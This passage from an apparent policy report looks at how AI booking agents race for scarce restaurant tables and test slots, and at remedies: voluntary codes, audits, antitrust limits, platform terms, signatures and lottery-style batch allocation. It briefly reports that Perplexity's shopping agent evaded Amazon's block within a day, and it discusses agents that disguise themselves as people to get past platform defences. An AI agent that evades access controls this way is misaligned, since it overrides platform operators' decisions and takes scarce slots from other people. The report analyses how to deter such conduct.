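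That year King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the code had worked. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level they would expect for its size and industry.

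Members were dirtier than non-members when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards, though the second finding is less certain. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, which removes any permanent differences between firms, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left during the period, so this test had limited power to detect an effect. The data therefore don't establish that the code harmed its members' performance, and there is no sign in them that it helped. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly 50%, and the improvement sped up after 1990 mainly among companies outside the programme.

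King and Lenox attribute the result to free riding. Every member gained from the programme's good name, whether or not it spent money on cleaner plants. A company with a poor record had the most to gain, since it could point to its membership as evidence of care after an accident. Outsiders couldn't tell which members were sincere. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) separates two parts of this problem: adverse selection, in which the worst performers are the most eager to join, and moral hazard, in which members make less effort once they have joined.

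Both problems would threaten a booking code. A developer whose accounts had just been banned for polling would have a strong reason to sign, and the badge on its website would look the same as every other signatory's.

Membership of a voluntary code might be valuable even if nobody's behaviour changed. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one chemical company's accident harmed the others more after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had formed its self-regulatory body. If a code gave developers similar protection from one another's scandals, they would have good reason to maintain it even if it did nothing for displaced customers.

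### What outside audits added

The chemical association eventually accepted much of this criticism. From 2005 it required independent auditors to certify every member, with renewal every three years. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either.

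The most likely reason is that the auditors checked procedures. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an earlier draft of the emissions study, explains that the certificate confirmed that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but did not require any particular level of emissions. A booking developer could pass an equivalent audit by maintaining a policy on responsible polling, even if its agents checked Resy every second.

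Some evidence is more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001, before certification, and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method gave 0.66 accidents, or roughly 15% on the same base. Members had selfish reasons to follow the safety advice, because an accident damages the company's own plant, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. On this reasoning, developers would readily follow a code's advice on preventing mistaken bookings, which annoy their own users, but would be more reluctant to follow its limits on sniping.

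Audits have also worked better in other settings. Vidovic and colleagues' draft cites two careful studies of ISO 14001, the international environmental management standard, in which certified plants cut pollution more than others did. King and Lenox point to American nuclear power, where an industry institute inspected plants and twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. That industry was small, its companies barely competed, and the regulator could punish any company that ignored the institute. Booking agents have none of these advantages. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, likewise concludes that effective programmes rely on outside pressure and impartial compliance checks.

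### What a booking code would need

Standards work on AI agents has so far concentrated on consent, payment and identity. An IETF working group is developing a signal that websites can use to refuse AI training, and Anthropic began to recognise a version of it in October 2026. The terms.txt proposal covers consent and payment for access. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, introduced separate controls in July for bots that search, train models or act for users. Other engineers are working on signed identities for agents. This work could help a platform identify who is visiting and why, but it does not address how many tables a visitor may hold. The closest thing to a polling limit is Crawl-delay, an unofficial line in robots.txt that sets a minimum wait between requests. Anthropic supports it "where appropriate".

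Responsible Care suggests that a booking code should limit conduct that an outsider can count. It might start with these limits:

| Tactic | Possible limit | Record needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive polling | One check per venue every 15 minutes, for all of a developer's users together | The platform's count of that developer's requests |
| Duplicate holds | One live hold or booking per user for each meal or appointment | A number linking every booking to the user's original request |
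| Cancellation sniping | A one-minute wait after the agent first sees a cancelled slot | The times at which the agent saw the slot and booked it |

The first limit covers all of a developer's users together because even modest separate checks would add up. Sharing the results of a check between users is technically easy. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI already answer one user's question from a page fetched for another, though their copies can be from 30 minutes to more than a day old, which is too stale for a contested table. Sharing also means the developer has to decide which of the users waiting for a table gets it. The code should set a rule for this too, perhaps a lottery, because otherwise developers could sell first place to their highest-paying subscribers.

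The one-minute wait matters mainly for agents that receive official alerts. An agent that checks every 15 minutes finds a cancelled table an average of seven and a half minutes after it reopens, so waiting another minute makes little difference. An agent that receives an alert can book within a second, and the wait gives the other people on the alert list time to pick up their phones.

The developer's own logs are not enough, because a dishonest developer could leave things out. An auditor could open ordinary accounts, request hard-to-get tables at restaurants that have agreed to help, and compare the platform's records with the developer's. If an agent breaks a limit on 1% of requests, a random sample of only 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one breach. The auditor should also test developers before they may display the badge, so that they can't use it to hide a poor record.

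Penalties have to exceed what a developer gains by cheating. In the earlier contest among ten developers, one that broke a truce gained $4.21 per contested attempt, or about $1,000 a year at 20 such attempts a month. A deposit slightly above that would be enough if a yearly audit always caught cheating, but it would have to double if the audit caught cheating only half the time. Larger developers would need to deposit more. Losing the badge would be a further penalty if platforms or venues gave certified agents better access.

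Companies that never sign a voluntary code are the hardest part of the problem, because the code has no power over them. The truce in that contest survived when one in ten was an unrestrained outsider, but not when two were. Outsiders may also be difficult to identify. Chen and colleagues traced xAI's requests to more than a thousand networks, and in a random sample of 100, only 38 came from hosting companies. A platform that sees this kind of traffic can't easily distinguish an outsider's agent from many individual diners.

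For self-hosted agents, publishers of booking tools could sign the voluntary code and ship their tools with its limits switched on and no "snipe" command. Model suppliers could train their models to respect the same limits. Owners could still get around both measures, so these would restrain careless owners more than determined ones.

### When competitors agree to compete less

A developer can decide on its own to poll less without breaking competition law, but ten developers who decide this together have agreed to try less hard for their customers. King and Lenox blame Responsible Care's failure on a lack of penalties, but they also mention that antitrust rules often limit the penalties an industry can impose on its own members.

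In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing automatically and weigh the effects of most other agreements. A cap on polling would probably fall into the second group, but good intentions alone would not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's defense of its ban on price bidding among engineers. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court did not accept that competition itself was the danger. Developers who defended a code by saying that racing for tables is unfair would be making a similar argument. They would do better to show that the code makes the market work, for example by releasing tables that duplicate holds had blocked.

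European Union law forbids anti-competitive agreements, including agreements about quality, under Article 101 of its main treaty. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A booking code should therefore leave every developer free to adopt stricter limits than the code requires.

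Open technical standards get more lenient treatment. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard normally raises no concern if anyone affected can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, everyone can use the result on fair terms, and nobody has to comply. The last condition conflicts with the need for penalties. Certification can avoid this conflict because a developer may sell any agent but may call it certified only if it passes the audit. An independent certifier, rather than a committee of rivals, should decide who loses certification. It should also keep the logs confidential, since competitors could learn from them which restaurants a developer's users want.

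American law offers a narrower protection. A 2004 statute requires courts to weigh the effects of an open standards body's work instead of condemning it automatically, and it can spare the body the usual triple damages. The statute doesn't extend this protection to the companies that take part.

If the EU standards route fails, developers can still argue that the benefits of their agreement outweigh the harm. They must show that it is no stricter than necessary, leaves real competition, and gives consumers a fair share of the gains. But much of the gain from restraint goes to people who book by hand, while the agents' users bear the loss. The Commission counts benefits to outsiders only if those outsiders are largely the same people as the customers the agreement harms. Developers could reply that the same diner books by hand one week and through an agent the next, but they would need evidence.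 The UK's Competition Act 1998 has a similar ban and exemption. British guidance lets companies count benefits to the whole public when they cooperate against climate change, but this concession doesn't cover restaurant bookings.

Under these rules, a limit on duplicate holds is the easiest part of a code to defend, because it leaves more tables for everyone, including the agents' own users. A delay on cancelled slots is harder to defend, since it mostly moves tables from one group of diners to another. Conditional restraint may be the riskiest part, because a public offer to compete less if rivals do the same is close to an invitation to form a cartel.

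## Conditions that booking platforms set for agents

A platform can make a cap on checks or bookings a condition of using its site, which binds even developers that would never have signed a voluntary code. Developers also don't have to agree with one another to compete less, which removes much of the legal risk. But the conditions have to make restraint more profitable than aggression. In the earlier contest, aggression was profitable only if its gain exceeded the chance of a ban multiplied by the value of the ordinary bookings that a banned developer would lose, and a platform can influence all three quantities.

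### From identification to exclusion

A platform first has to know which developer's agent is making a request. Otherwise it can limit only accounts and internet addresses, and a developer with many users has many of both. If each account may make 20 checks an hour, a developer with 500 users can send 10,000 checks an hour without any account breaking the rule. A limit on each developer's total checks at each restaurant would prevent this.

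Once a platform limits how many requests an agent can make, it can refuse the extra requests or answer them from a copy of its availability data that is a few minutes old, so that constant checking reveals nothing new. The platform could also alert agents when a table opens, as Resy does for diners. Agents would then have no reason to poll, but they would still race to respond to the alert.

OpenTable's *Terms of Use* restrict duplicate holds by letting a diner book only one table, or join only one waitlist, for any one meal time. OpenTable also suspends accounts after four no-shows in 12 months, but a diner who cancels at least 30 minutes ahead is not a no-show. Under the no-show rule alone, an agent could keep a spare table all week and cancel it 31 minutes before dinner without risking suspension. The one-table limit forbids this, but only on OpenTable, so the same user could hold another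 table on Resy. Mergers narrow this gap, as when Resy brought Tock's restaurants onto its own platform, which now covers more than 25,000 venues.

A deposit that the restaurant deducts from the bill costs diners nothing if they turn up, so it discourages spare bookings but not the race for a table. A fee that the restaurant keeps also makes winning less valuable. In the contest among ten agents for a table worth $10, the agents together spent $9.00. If the winner pays a $5 fee, the table is worth only $5 to each user, and the agents' total spending falls to $4.50.

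New York's Double Chicken Please charges a booking fee of $2.50 per person. Its co-founder Faye Chen told Resy that fraudulent reservations had dropped, but she gave no figures. The restaurant also began checking IDs at the door and stopped guests from holding several reservations within a set period, so the fee may explain only part of the drop.

The person banned is usually the diner, as with the Resy account that searched for a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib. OpenTable treats an agent's actions as those of its user and expects the user to review them. That is reasonable for a booking in the wrong name, which the user can see. It makes less sense for polling, because the developer normally chooses how often the agent checks for tables, and the user may never find out.

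Platforms already have a better model in their rules for human intermediaries. Tock's *Concierge Agreement* (2024) covers people who book on behalf of guests. A concierge must tell the guest about any deposit and the cancellation policy, get consent before booking, and normally pay with the concierge's own card. If the guest later denies agreeing to a paid booking, the concierge must cover the refund and Tock's costs. Tock can also withdraw access at any time. Under similar terms for agents, Instinct's developer might have had to pay the $200 cancellation fee for the table its user in Los Angeles never authorised.

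An official connection gives the developer more to lose. Suppose it raises earnings on an ordinary booking from 50 to 75 cents, because fewer bookings fail and the agent no longer has to find its way around a web page. The table applies this to the earlier developer with 980 ordinary bookings and 20 contested attempts a month. The last row assumes that the platform blocks every other route and charges 55 cents per booking:

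| Access | Developer's monthly loss from a ban | Ban probability needed while rivals race | Ban probability needed while rivals hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No official connection | $490 | 0.3% | 17% |
| Free official connection | $735 | 0.2% | 11% |
| Official connection with a 55-cent fee | $196 | 0.8% | 43% |

A platform that charges developers high fees for access weakens its threat to shut them out, because the fees reduce what developers earn from ordinary bookings and therefore what they would lose by being excluded.

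### How airlines charge travel agencies

Airlines have dealt with wasteful bookings by intermediaries for decades. Travel agencies often book through a global distribution system, a network such as Amadeus, Sabre or Travelport that connects them to many airlines. The airline pays the network for bookings, so a booking that nobody intends to use can cost the airline money as well as block a seat.

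Airlines commonly forbid duplicate bookings, which reserve more than one seat for a passenger who can use only one, and speculative bookings, which are made without a definite customer. They also forbid churning, in which an agency repeatedly cancels and remakes the same booking, often to avoid the payment deadline. An AI agent could similarly keep renewing a ten-minute hold on a restaurant table until its user decides.

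The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, provides common rules for enforcement. Its Resolution 830a covers the consequences of breaking ticketing and reservation procedures, and Resolution 850m governs agency debit memos, the bills airlines send to agencies. An airline normally has nine months from the final travel date to send one through IATA's settlement system, and the agency can dispute it. If the charge stands, the system collects it along with the agency's payments for tickets, so the airline doesn't have to sue. An agency that doesn't pay can lose its ability to issue tickets.

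Each airline sets its own charges for duplicate bookings and churning. Airlines seldom publish counts of either from before and after they introduce a charge, so the effect is hard to judge. Agencies still receive debit memos for both, so the charges have not ended these practices, though they may have made them rarer.

Travel companies also watch the number of searches per booking, known as the look-to-book ratio. Duffel, which sells app developers a connection to many airlines, has included 1,500 searches per booking in its price and charged half a cent for each search beyond that. If an agent checks a restaurant every 15 minutes for three weeks, and one in ten of these three-week attempts succeeds, it makes 20,160 checks for each table it gets. If the restaurant's booking platform charged as Duffel has, the developer would owe $93.30 per table, which few people would pay for a $10 advantage.

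However, a developer with mostly ordinary bookings would avoid the charge. Its 980 ordinary bookings would allow it 1.47 million searches, while 20 attempts at contested tables would use only about 40,000. The fee would stop a specialist in hard-to-get tables but not a general assistant that polls just as often for each such table. To restrain both, a platform would have to count searches separately for each restaurant.

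Airlines' debit memos may be the most useful idea for booking platforms to borrow, because they charge the intermediary that misbehaved rather than the passenger. Airlines can do this because they know which agency made each booking and already have a way to collect from it. To do the same, booking platforms would need developers to register, and perhaps to leave a deposit.

### Whom the platforms let in

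Resy admits agents by invitation and removes accounts that misuse its platform. Because Resy controls what agents can do through its ChatGPT and Claude connections, it could limit their availability checks or table holds without detecting them first.

OpenTable's terms come closest to forbidding the three tactics. They bar AI tools, including those that operate a user's browser, from searching or monitoring the site unless OpenTable has authorised them. That exception allows for OpenTable's partnership with Muse. The terms also forbid putting a "disproportionately large load" on the service, but OpenTable alone decides what that means, so a developer can't tell whether checking every 15 minutes is acceptable. Another clause forbids using the site for benchmarking, which might prevent an independent auditor from comparing how different agents behave there.

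Yelp turns away agents whose developers don't pay for its data licensing programme, according to a report from The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). In July, shortly before it began taking bookings through ChatGPT, Yelp agreed to license its reviews and other business information to OpenAI, as Axios' *Yelp partners with ChatGPT to surface reviews* (2026) reported. PYMNTS's *Yelp Lets Users Book Tables From Within ChatGPT* (2026) notes that Yelp gets more than 70% of its American web traffic from Google, which gives it a strong reason to want another source of diners.

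Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026) describes blocks by several companies. Delta Air Lines stops agents from booking tickets for users, and JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab keep agents out of customer accounts for security reasons. Users have also reported losing access to Amtrak and Cars.com. Early in 2026, eBay changed its user agreement to forbid agents from placing orders without human review unless eBay permits it. In November, American Express, which backs Resy, warned its customers that agents using their login details might no longer be able to connect.

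Other companies want the business that agents bring. Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy have arrangements with Meta that let Muse shop on their sites, and Shopify has opened its network of shops to agents. In travel, Holmes and McLaughlin's *Why Expedia Won't Fight ChatGPT's Travel Ambitions* contrasts Expedia with Amazon, which could lose advertising revenue because of shopping agents.

The conditions that booking platforms set for agents do very little to reward restraint. A developer gains access by paying, signing a partnership or choosing a site that allows agents, and a restraint policy does not appear to improve its terms. Private contracts may contain limits that outsiders can't see, but a restrained developer can't use unpublished limits to show its users why an aggressive rival is a worse choice.

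### What a signature proves

A platform can reward good conduct only if it can reliably recognise each developer. A name alone is easy to fake, because any program can label its requests as coming from ChatGPT. Web Bot Auth, a method that engineers are developing through the Internet Engineering Task Force, replaces this label with a cryptographic signature.

The developer creates two matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a known web address. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the signature covers details such as the site it is visiting and the signature's expiry time. The platform looks up the published key and uses it to check the signature. An impostor can copy the agent's name but can't produce a valid signature without the secret key, and an old signature soon stops working.

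Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature for shopping. Visa approves the agents that take part. The signed request indicates whether the agent is browsing or paying, and can include information that helps the merchant recognise the customer. This would suit a restaurant that takes deposits, but would be less useful for free reservations, where Visa has no payment to process.

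A signature helps a booking platform trace misconduct to an agent's owner, but it doesn't prevent the misconduct. An agent with a valid signature can still check a page every second and hold five tables. The owner of a self-hosted agent can also evade penalties tied to its signature by creating a new pair of keys in seconds.

Platforms could solve that problem by making a new identity expensive. Suppose a developer had to put down a $500 registration deposit and lost it if banned. That is about what a cheat would gain in six months from breaking the truce in the earlier contest, at $84 a month. Hobbyists could not easily afford the deposit, so a platform might let in unregistered agents with a much lower limit on checks. A few checks a day may be enough for a person who wants one dinner reservation.

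### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main legal test of whether a website can keep agents out is a shopping case, Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon objected that the assistant used customers' accounts without identifying itself. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon said in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version that evaded it within 24 hours. Amazon's lawyer then sent a cease-and-desist letter (Kaba 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*), and Amazon sued in November.

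Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and on a similar Californian law. According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, Perplexity answered that an agent inherits its user's permissions. On this view, a customer who may log in and buy toothpaste may also have software do it.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order pending the full case. She found strong evidence that Comet, Perplexity's shopping agent, entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. She relied on an earlier case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, which had entered users' accounts with their consent. Jones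 Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) adds that she ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected. The appeals court suspended the order about a week later.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out the injunction. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the decision depended on who accesses Amazon. Comet runs on the user's own computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could make ordinary users criminals.

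The win was narrow, since the court did not hold that an agent has every right its user has. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the judges carefully limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" in this case. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Claims under contract law and other legal theories also remain open.

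WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises developers to avoid direct connections between their servers and the sites their tools visit. An agent that polls Resy all night while its user's laptop is closed probably runs on the developer's servers, so its developer may not be able to use Perplexity's defence. A self-hosted agent on the user's own machine seems more like Perplexity's Comet.

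In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a closer precedent. In 2007 Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers get scarce seats. Goldman says the brokers operated the software while RMG relayed their requests through many internet addresses to avoid blocks. A developer that helps its agents evade a polling limit in this way might also be responsible for what they do, even if a user starts each request.

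Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers showed. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported the new complaint on 21 September, just after Amazon began blocking Muse. The case is back in the district court, which has not issued a final judgment on Amazon's claims.

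The argument that agents inherit their users' rights matters less for contested bookings than for shopping. Even if a court accepted it completely, an agent could book only one table per meal on OpenTable, because its user may book only one. The rule against overloading the site also applies to everyone. A platform that limits conduct by people and agents alike therefore has a stronger position than one that simply bans AI.

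### Disguise, favouritism and the telephone

Blocking can put developers at a disadvantage if their agents identify themselves, because agents that imitate people may still get in. KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?* (2026) describes new terms at the kitchenware retailer Williams-Sonoma that require automated tools to identify themselves and bar customers' agents from shopping without the company's written permission. Agents can also trigger defences meant for other software, since websites sometimes mistake them for scrapers, programs that copy a site's content (Parvez, *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, 2026).

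Platforms can address this by rewarding developers that declare their agents. In the earlier example, an official connection adds 25 cents to each of 980 ordinary bookings, or $245 a month. A developer that hides its agents gives up that money even if it is never caught, and gains at most $84 from aggression. But a developer could use the official connection for ordinary tables and a disguised agent for contested ones. Platforms would therefore still have to look for hidden agents, for example by checking whether users of an official connection also receive an unusually large share of contested tables. They should punish disguise more severely than excess checks by a declared agent.

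Platforms may also use good conduct as an excuse to favour themselves. Amazon has a shopping assistant, Rufus, and a service called Buy For Me (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025), and Williams-Sonoma allows its own AI agent, Olive. According to Constantin, one of Amazon's complaints about Muse is that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. This harms Amazon's ability to steer customers but doesn't displace anyone from a queue. EFF, the digital rights group, argues more generally that website operators lock out bots because they fear losing advertising and licensing revenue.

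Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. This is a fair point about consent, and agents can create security risks, but neither justifies different limits for a platform's own agent. If OpenTable allows one check every 15 minutes, its own assistant and a paying partner's should obey the same limit, and a small developer should be able to qualify by passing a conduct test. Publishing the limits and the reasons for each ban would let outsiders verify this. Booking platforms have little incentive to do so unless restaurants or regulators insist, so the concern that they will favor their own agents largely remains.

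A strict platform could also lose business to a lenient one, much as a restrained developer can. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, summarises Meta's response to the blocks as a claim that a company that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer behind it. This may be true for ordinary meals, since a diner refused by one platform can eat at a restaurant on another. It is less true of a particular Saturday table, which a restaurant usually offers through only one platform. Platforms therefore have the most freedom to be strict about bookings of this kind, which are also the ones where strictness matters most.

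Finally, restaurants can leave online booking altogether, as Strauss would like to do in London. A platform's ban then has no effect on agents that call by phone, and developers have less to lose from being banned. If half of a developer's ordinary bookings moved to the phone, a ban would cost it $245 a month instead of $490, and the ban probability needed to protect a truce would rise from 17% to 34%. A shift that large seems unlikely, because restaurants with empty tables still need to be easy to book. The restaurants with the most reason to leave are those that fill every table anyway, and they supply few of a developer's ordinary bookings.

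## Tests of booking rules that do not reward speed

A restaurant that fills every table can keep online booking and still avoid a race for tables by changing how it chooses among people who want the same slot. Under batch allocation, a platform collects requests over a period, such as a day, and then allocates the slots together, by lottery if there are too few. A request that arrives in the first second has the same chance as one that arrives in the last hour, so polling and sniping give no advantage. In the earlier contest among ten agents, a developer's chance of winning fell from 10% to 1.1% if it alone held back. In a lottery with one entry per diner, its chance would stay at 10%.

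### Ten applicants and two slots

Suppose ten people want two slots, and three of them have agents that book within a second of release. If the venue serves whoever comes first, those three each have a two-in-three chance of a slot and the other seven have none. If one of the three agents adopts a restraint policy, its user has no chance either. If the venue instead collects requests in a batch and draws at random, all ten have a one-in-five chance, whether their agents check every second or send one request and wait.

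On Thursday one of the winners cancels. Under first-come-first-served rules, the slot reappears at once and the third agent, which has been watching the page, takes it. Under batch allocation, the slot goes into the next batch. If the eight people who missed out all ask again, each has a one-in-eight chance.

This delay also stops scalpers from rebooking false-name slots for their customers. Hagenbach and Kübler (2021) further argue in *Allocation of online appointments* that false names hurt the scalper's own customers. Suppose a scalper enters one real customer and ten invented ones alongside the nine other applicants. With twenty entries for two slots, the customer's chance falls from 20% to 10%, so the customer would do better to apply directly, for free.

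### The laboratory test

Hakimov and colleagues tested these rules on 240 people in Berlin, in groups of five appointment seekers and one scalper. Each round had four slots, and either all five seekers wanted one or only three did. A slot was worth between 50 and 100 points to a seeker, and each point was worth two cents. The scalper could pay 150 points to enter the market and set a price. The seekers then chose between paying it and applying directly.

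Under first-come-first-served rules, the scalper could take all four slots before anyone else. Under batch allocation, the scalper could submit up to ten million applications in invented names but could not sell any slots they won. Each group played five rounds under each combination of rule and demand, then repeated all four combinations. The table gives the results from the repeat, when everyone had some experience. The researchers scaled the seekers' earnings to make the two levels of demand comparable.

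| | First come, five seekers | First come, three seekers | Batch, five seekers | Batch, three seekers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scalpers who entered** | 79% | 47% | 20.5% | 7.5% |
| **Seekers' average earnings (points)** | 37 | 55 | 69 | 74 |

Scalpers had to learn that the batch was unprofitable. With five seekers, 29 of the 40 scalpers entered in the first batch round, but only six did in the last. Across those rounds, scalpers entered 137 times and profited twice, by 15 points each time.

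Batch allocation didn't create more appointments. With five seekers, it and the first-come-first-served rule each filled about 90% of the slots. The batch also gave up a small advantage of the black market, where the people who value a slot most are the most likely to pay for it. The researchers ranked the five seekers in each round from one, for the person who valued a slot most, to five. When four of them got a slot, those four had an average rank of 2.88 under first-come-first-served and 3.01 under the batch. Perfect sorting would give 2.5 and chance would give 3, so the scalpers did not sort people very well.

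The experiment assumed that scalpers were faster and did not test personal agents, which book in their users' real names and have nothing to resell. For these agents, the case for a batch rests mainly on calculated lottery odds. The experiment also provides evidence that people notice when an advantage has disappeared and stop paying for it. Users who pay extra for a fast agent might do the same, and a restrained developer would then have less to fear from its rivals.

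### What speed costs in the stock market

Economists have measured a race among stock traders that is similar to the race for restaurant tables, which nobody has measured. When news changes what a share is worth, offers at the old price remain for an instant, and the first trader to reach them makes a profit. Exchanges process orders one at a time, so one order has to come first even if all traders learn the news at the same moment.

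*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) found that competition, which would normally reduce such an easy profit, had only raised the speed a trader needed to win it. A faster trader takes the profit from a slower one but doesn't stop the next gap from opening, so traders kept buying speed. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) gives the example of a private communications line that cost $300 million. Faster booking agents likewise don't reduce the value of a seat that sells for $50 but is worth $200.

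Budish and his co-authors propose frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then trades them all at a single price. A tiny lead in speed rarely matters under this rule. If several traders want the same outdated offer, they must outbid one another for it, so most of the profit goes to whoever made the offer.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured the races on the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary trading records show only the winners, so they used the messages between traders and the exchange, which include failed attempts. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* puts the sample at 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015. Each share in the FTSE 100 index had about one race a minute. A typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second,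 and races made up about 20% of all trading. Six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses.

The races cost investors about $5 on every $100,000 traded, or roughly $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending them would cut the cost of liquidity (what investors pay to trade promptly) by 17%.

Booking platforms could copy the method by examining failed booking attempts. Confirmed bookings show who got each table, but only failed attempts show who missed out and by how much time. If people regularly lost tables to accounts that were half a second faster, the platform could count those displaced customers, a count no one has at present.

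The remedy is harder to apply to bookings than the method. A stock auction ends at a price where the number of shares on sale matches the number that people want to buy. A lottery leaves a restaurant table underpriced, so the losers still want it and their agents have a reason to look for another advantage. The batch also has to be longer, because a tenth of a second would put all agents on equal terms but still shut out a person who needs five seconds to tap a button. For residence-permit appointments in France, Hagenbach and Kübler suggest a one-week batch.

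### Britain's driving tests

Britain still allocates driving tests first come, first served, but it has tried to control the race for them by tying each booking to a named person. Until January 2025, instructors could book tests even for people they weren't teaching, according to Auto Express's *Driving test booking rules shake-up* (2026). In November 2025 the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs the tests, announced stricter rules. DVSA's *End of the road for unofficial driving test booking services* (2026) sets out the dates. On 31 March 2026 the number of times a learner could change a booking fell from six to two. On 12 May it became illegal for anyone but the learner to book a test. From 9 June a learner could move a test only to one of the three nearest centres.

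DVSA's *Listening, learning, changing* (2026) reports what happened over the following months:

| | End of March 2026 | End of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments still available to book | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| Test centres showing a 24-week wait | 182 | 143 |
| Median wait between booking and test | 9.0 weeks | 11.1 weeks |

The median wait had fallen to 10.3 weeks by October, although DVSA had expected an increase as it closed the unofficial routes to earlier tests. How much the booking rules contributed to the better availability is unclear, because DVSA also had 10.9% more examiners than a year earlier and carried out about 15% more tests in July than in the previous July. In *Driving test wait times finally dip below 20 weeks*, Jervis credits the number of tests.

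None of these figures shows who got the tests, which is what the reform was meant to change. DVSA told instructors in *Changes to the driving test booking rules* (2026) that it was aiming for fairness and that waits might stay much the same. A better measure would be the share of short-notice tests, before and after May, that went to learners who had never used a cancellation service.

The new rules still reward persistent checking, which people find tedious and agents can do easily. According to DVSA's *Driving test appointments*, a new week of tests opens at 6 a.m. every Monday, 24 weeks ahead, while earlier slots can appear at any time. Most centres have no waiting list, and DVSA sends no alerts. It advises learners who want an earlier test to keep checking, though not repeatedly over a short period.

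DVSA bans apps and bots from the service and blocks people who search too often. But the only identity check it added in May was a declaration by the learner, so an agent that searches slowly with the learner's own details may be hard to tell from the learner. Learners can also get around the limit on changes by cancelling and booking again, which gives them two new changes. An agent that can do both within a second is much less likely than a person to lose the new slot in between.

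Some of the trade has already adapted. Driving Test Cancellations 4All has advertised a service that searches test centres "thousands of times a day" and can book automatically. Its *How To Book A Driving Test* now promotes a service that finds learners someone to swap tests with, at £18 for six months of "unlimited" swaps. The learners make the swap themselves by phoning DVSA, which does not endorse any such service. They cannot swap without limit, because DVSA's *Changes to driving test booking rules in 2026* counts each swap as one of a learner's two changes.

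The British rules ban restrained agents as well as aggressive ones, so a developer gains nothing under them by restraining its agent. They also exclude human helpers. Instructors have complained that they can no longer even see which tests are available, and DVSA is working on a way for learners who need support to appoint someone to deal with the agency for them.

A batch would avoid much of this, because it wouldn't matter who or what submitted the request. Driving tests are unusually well suited to a batch, since every booking already requires a licence number and DVSA could easily limit each number to one entry. When an instructor proposed a queue for each test centre, DVSA replied that this would be a significant change that would need careful thought about fairness and practicality.

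### One person, one entry

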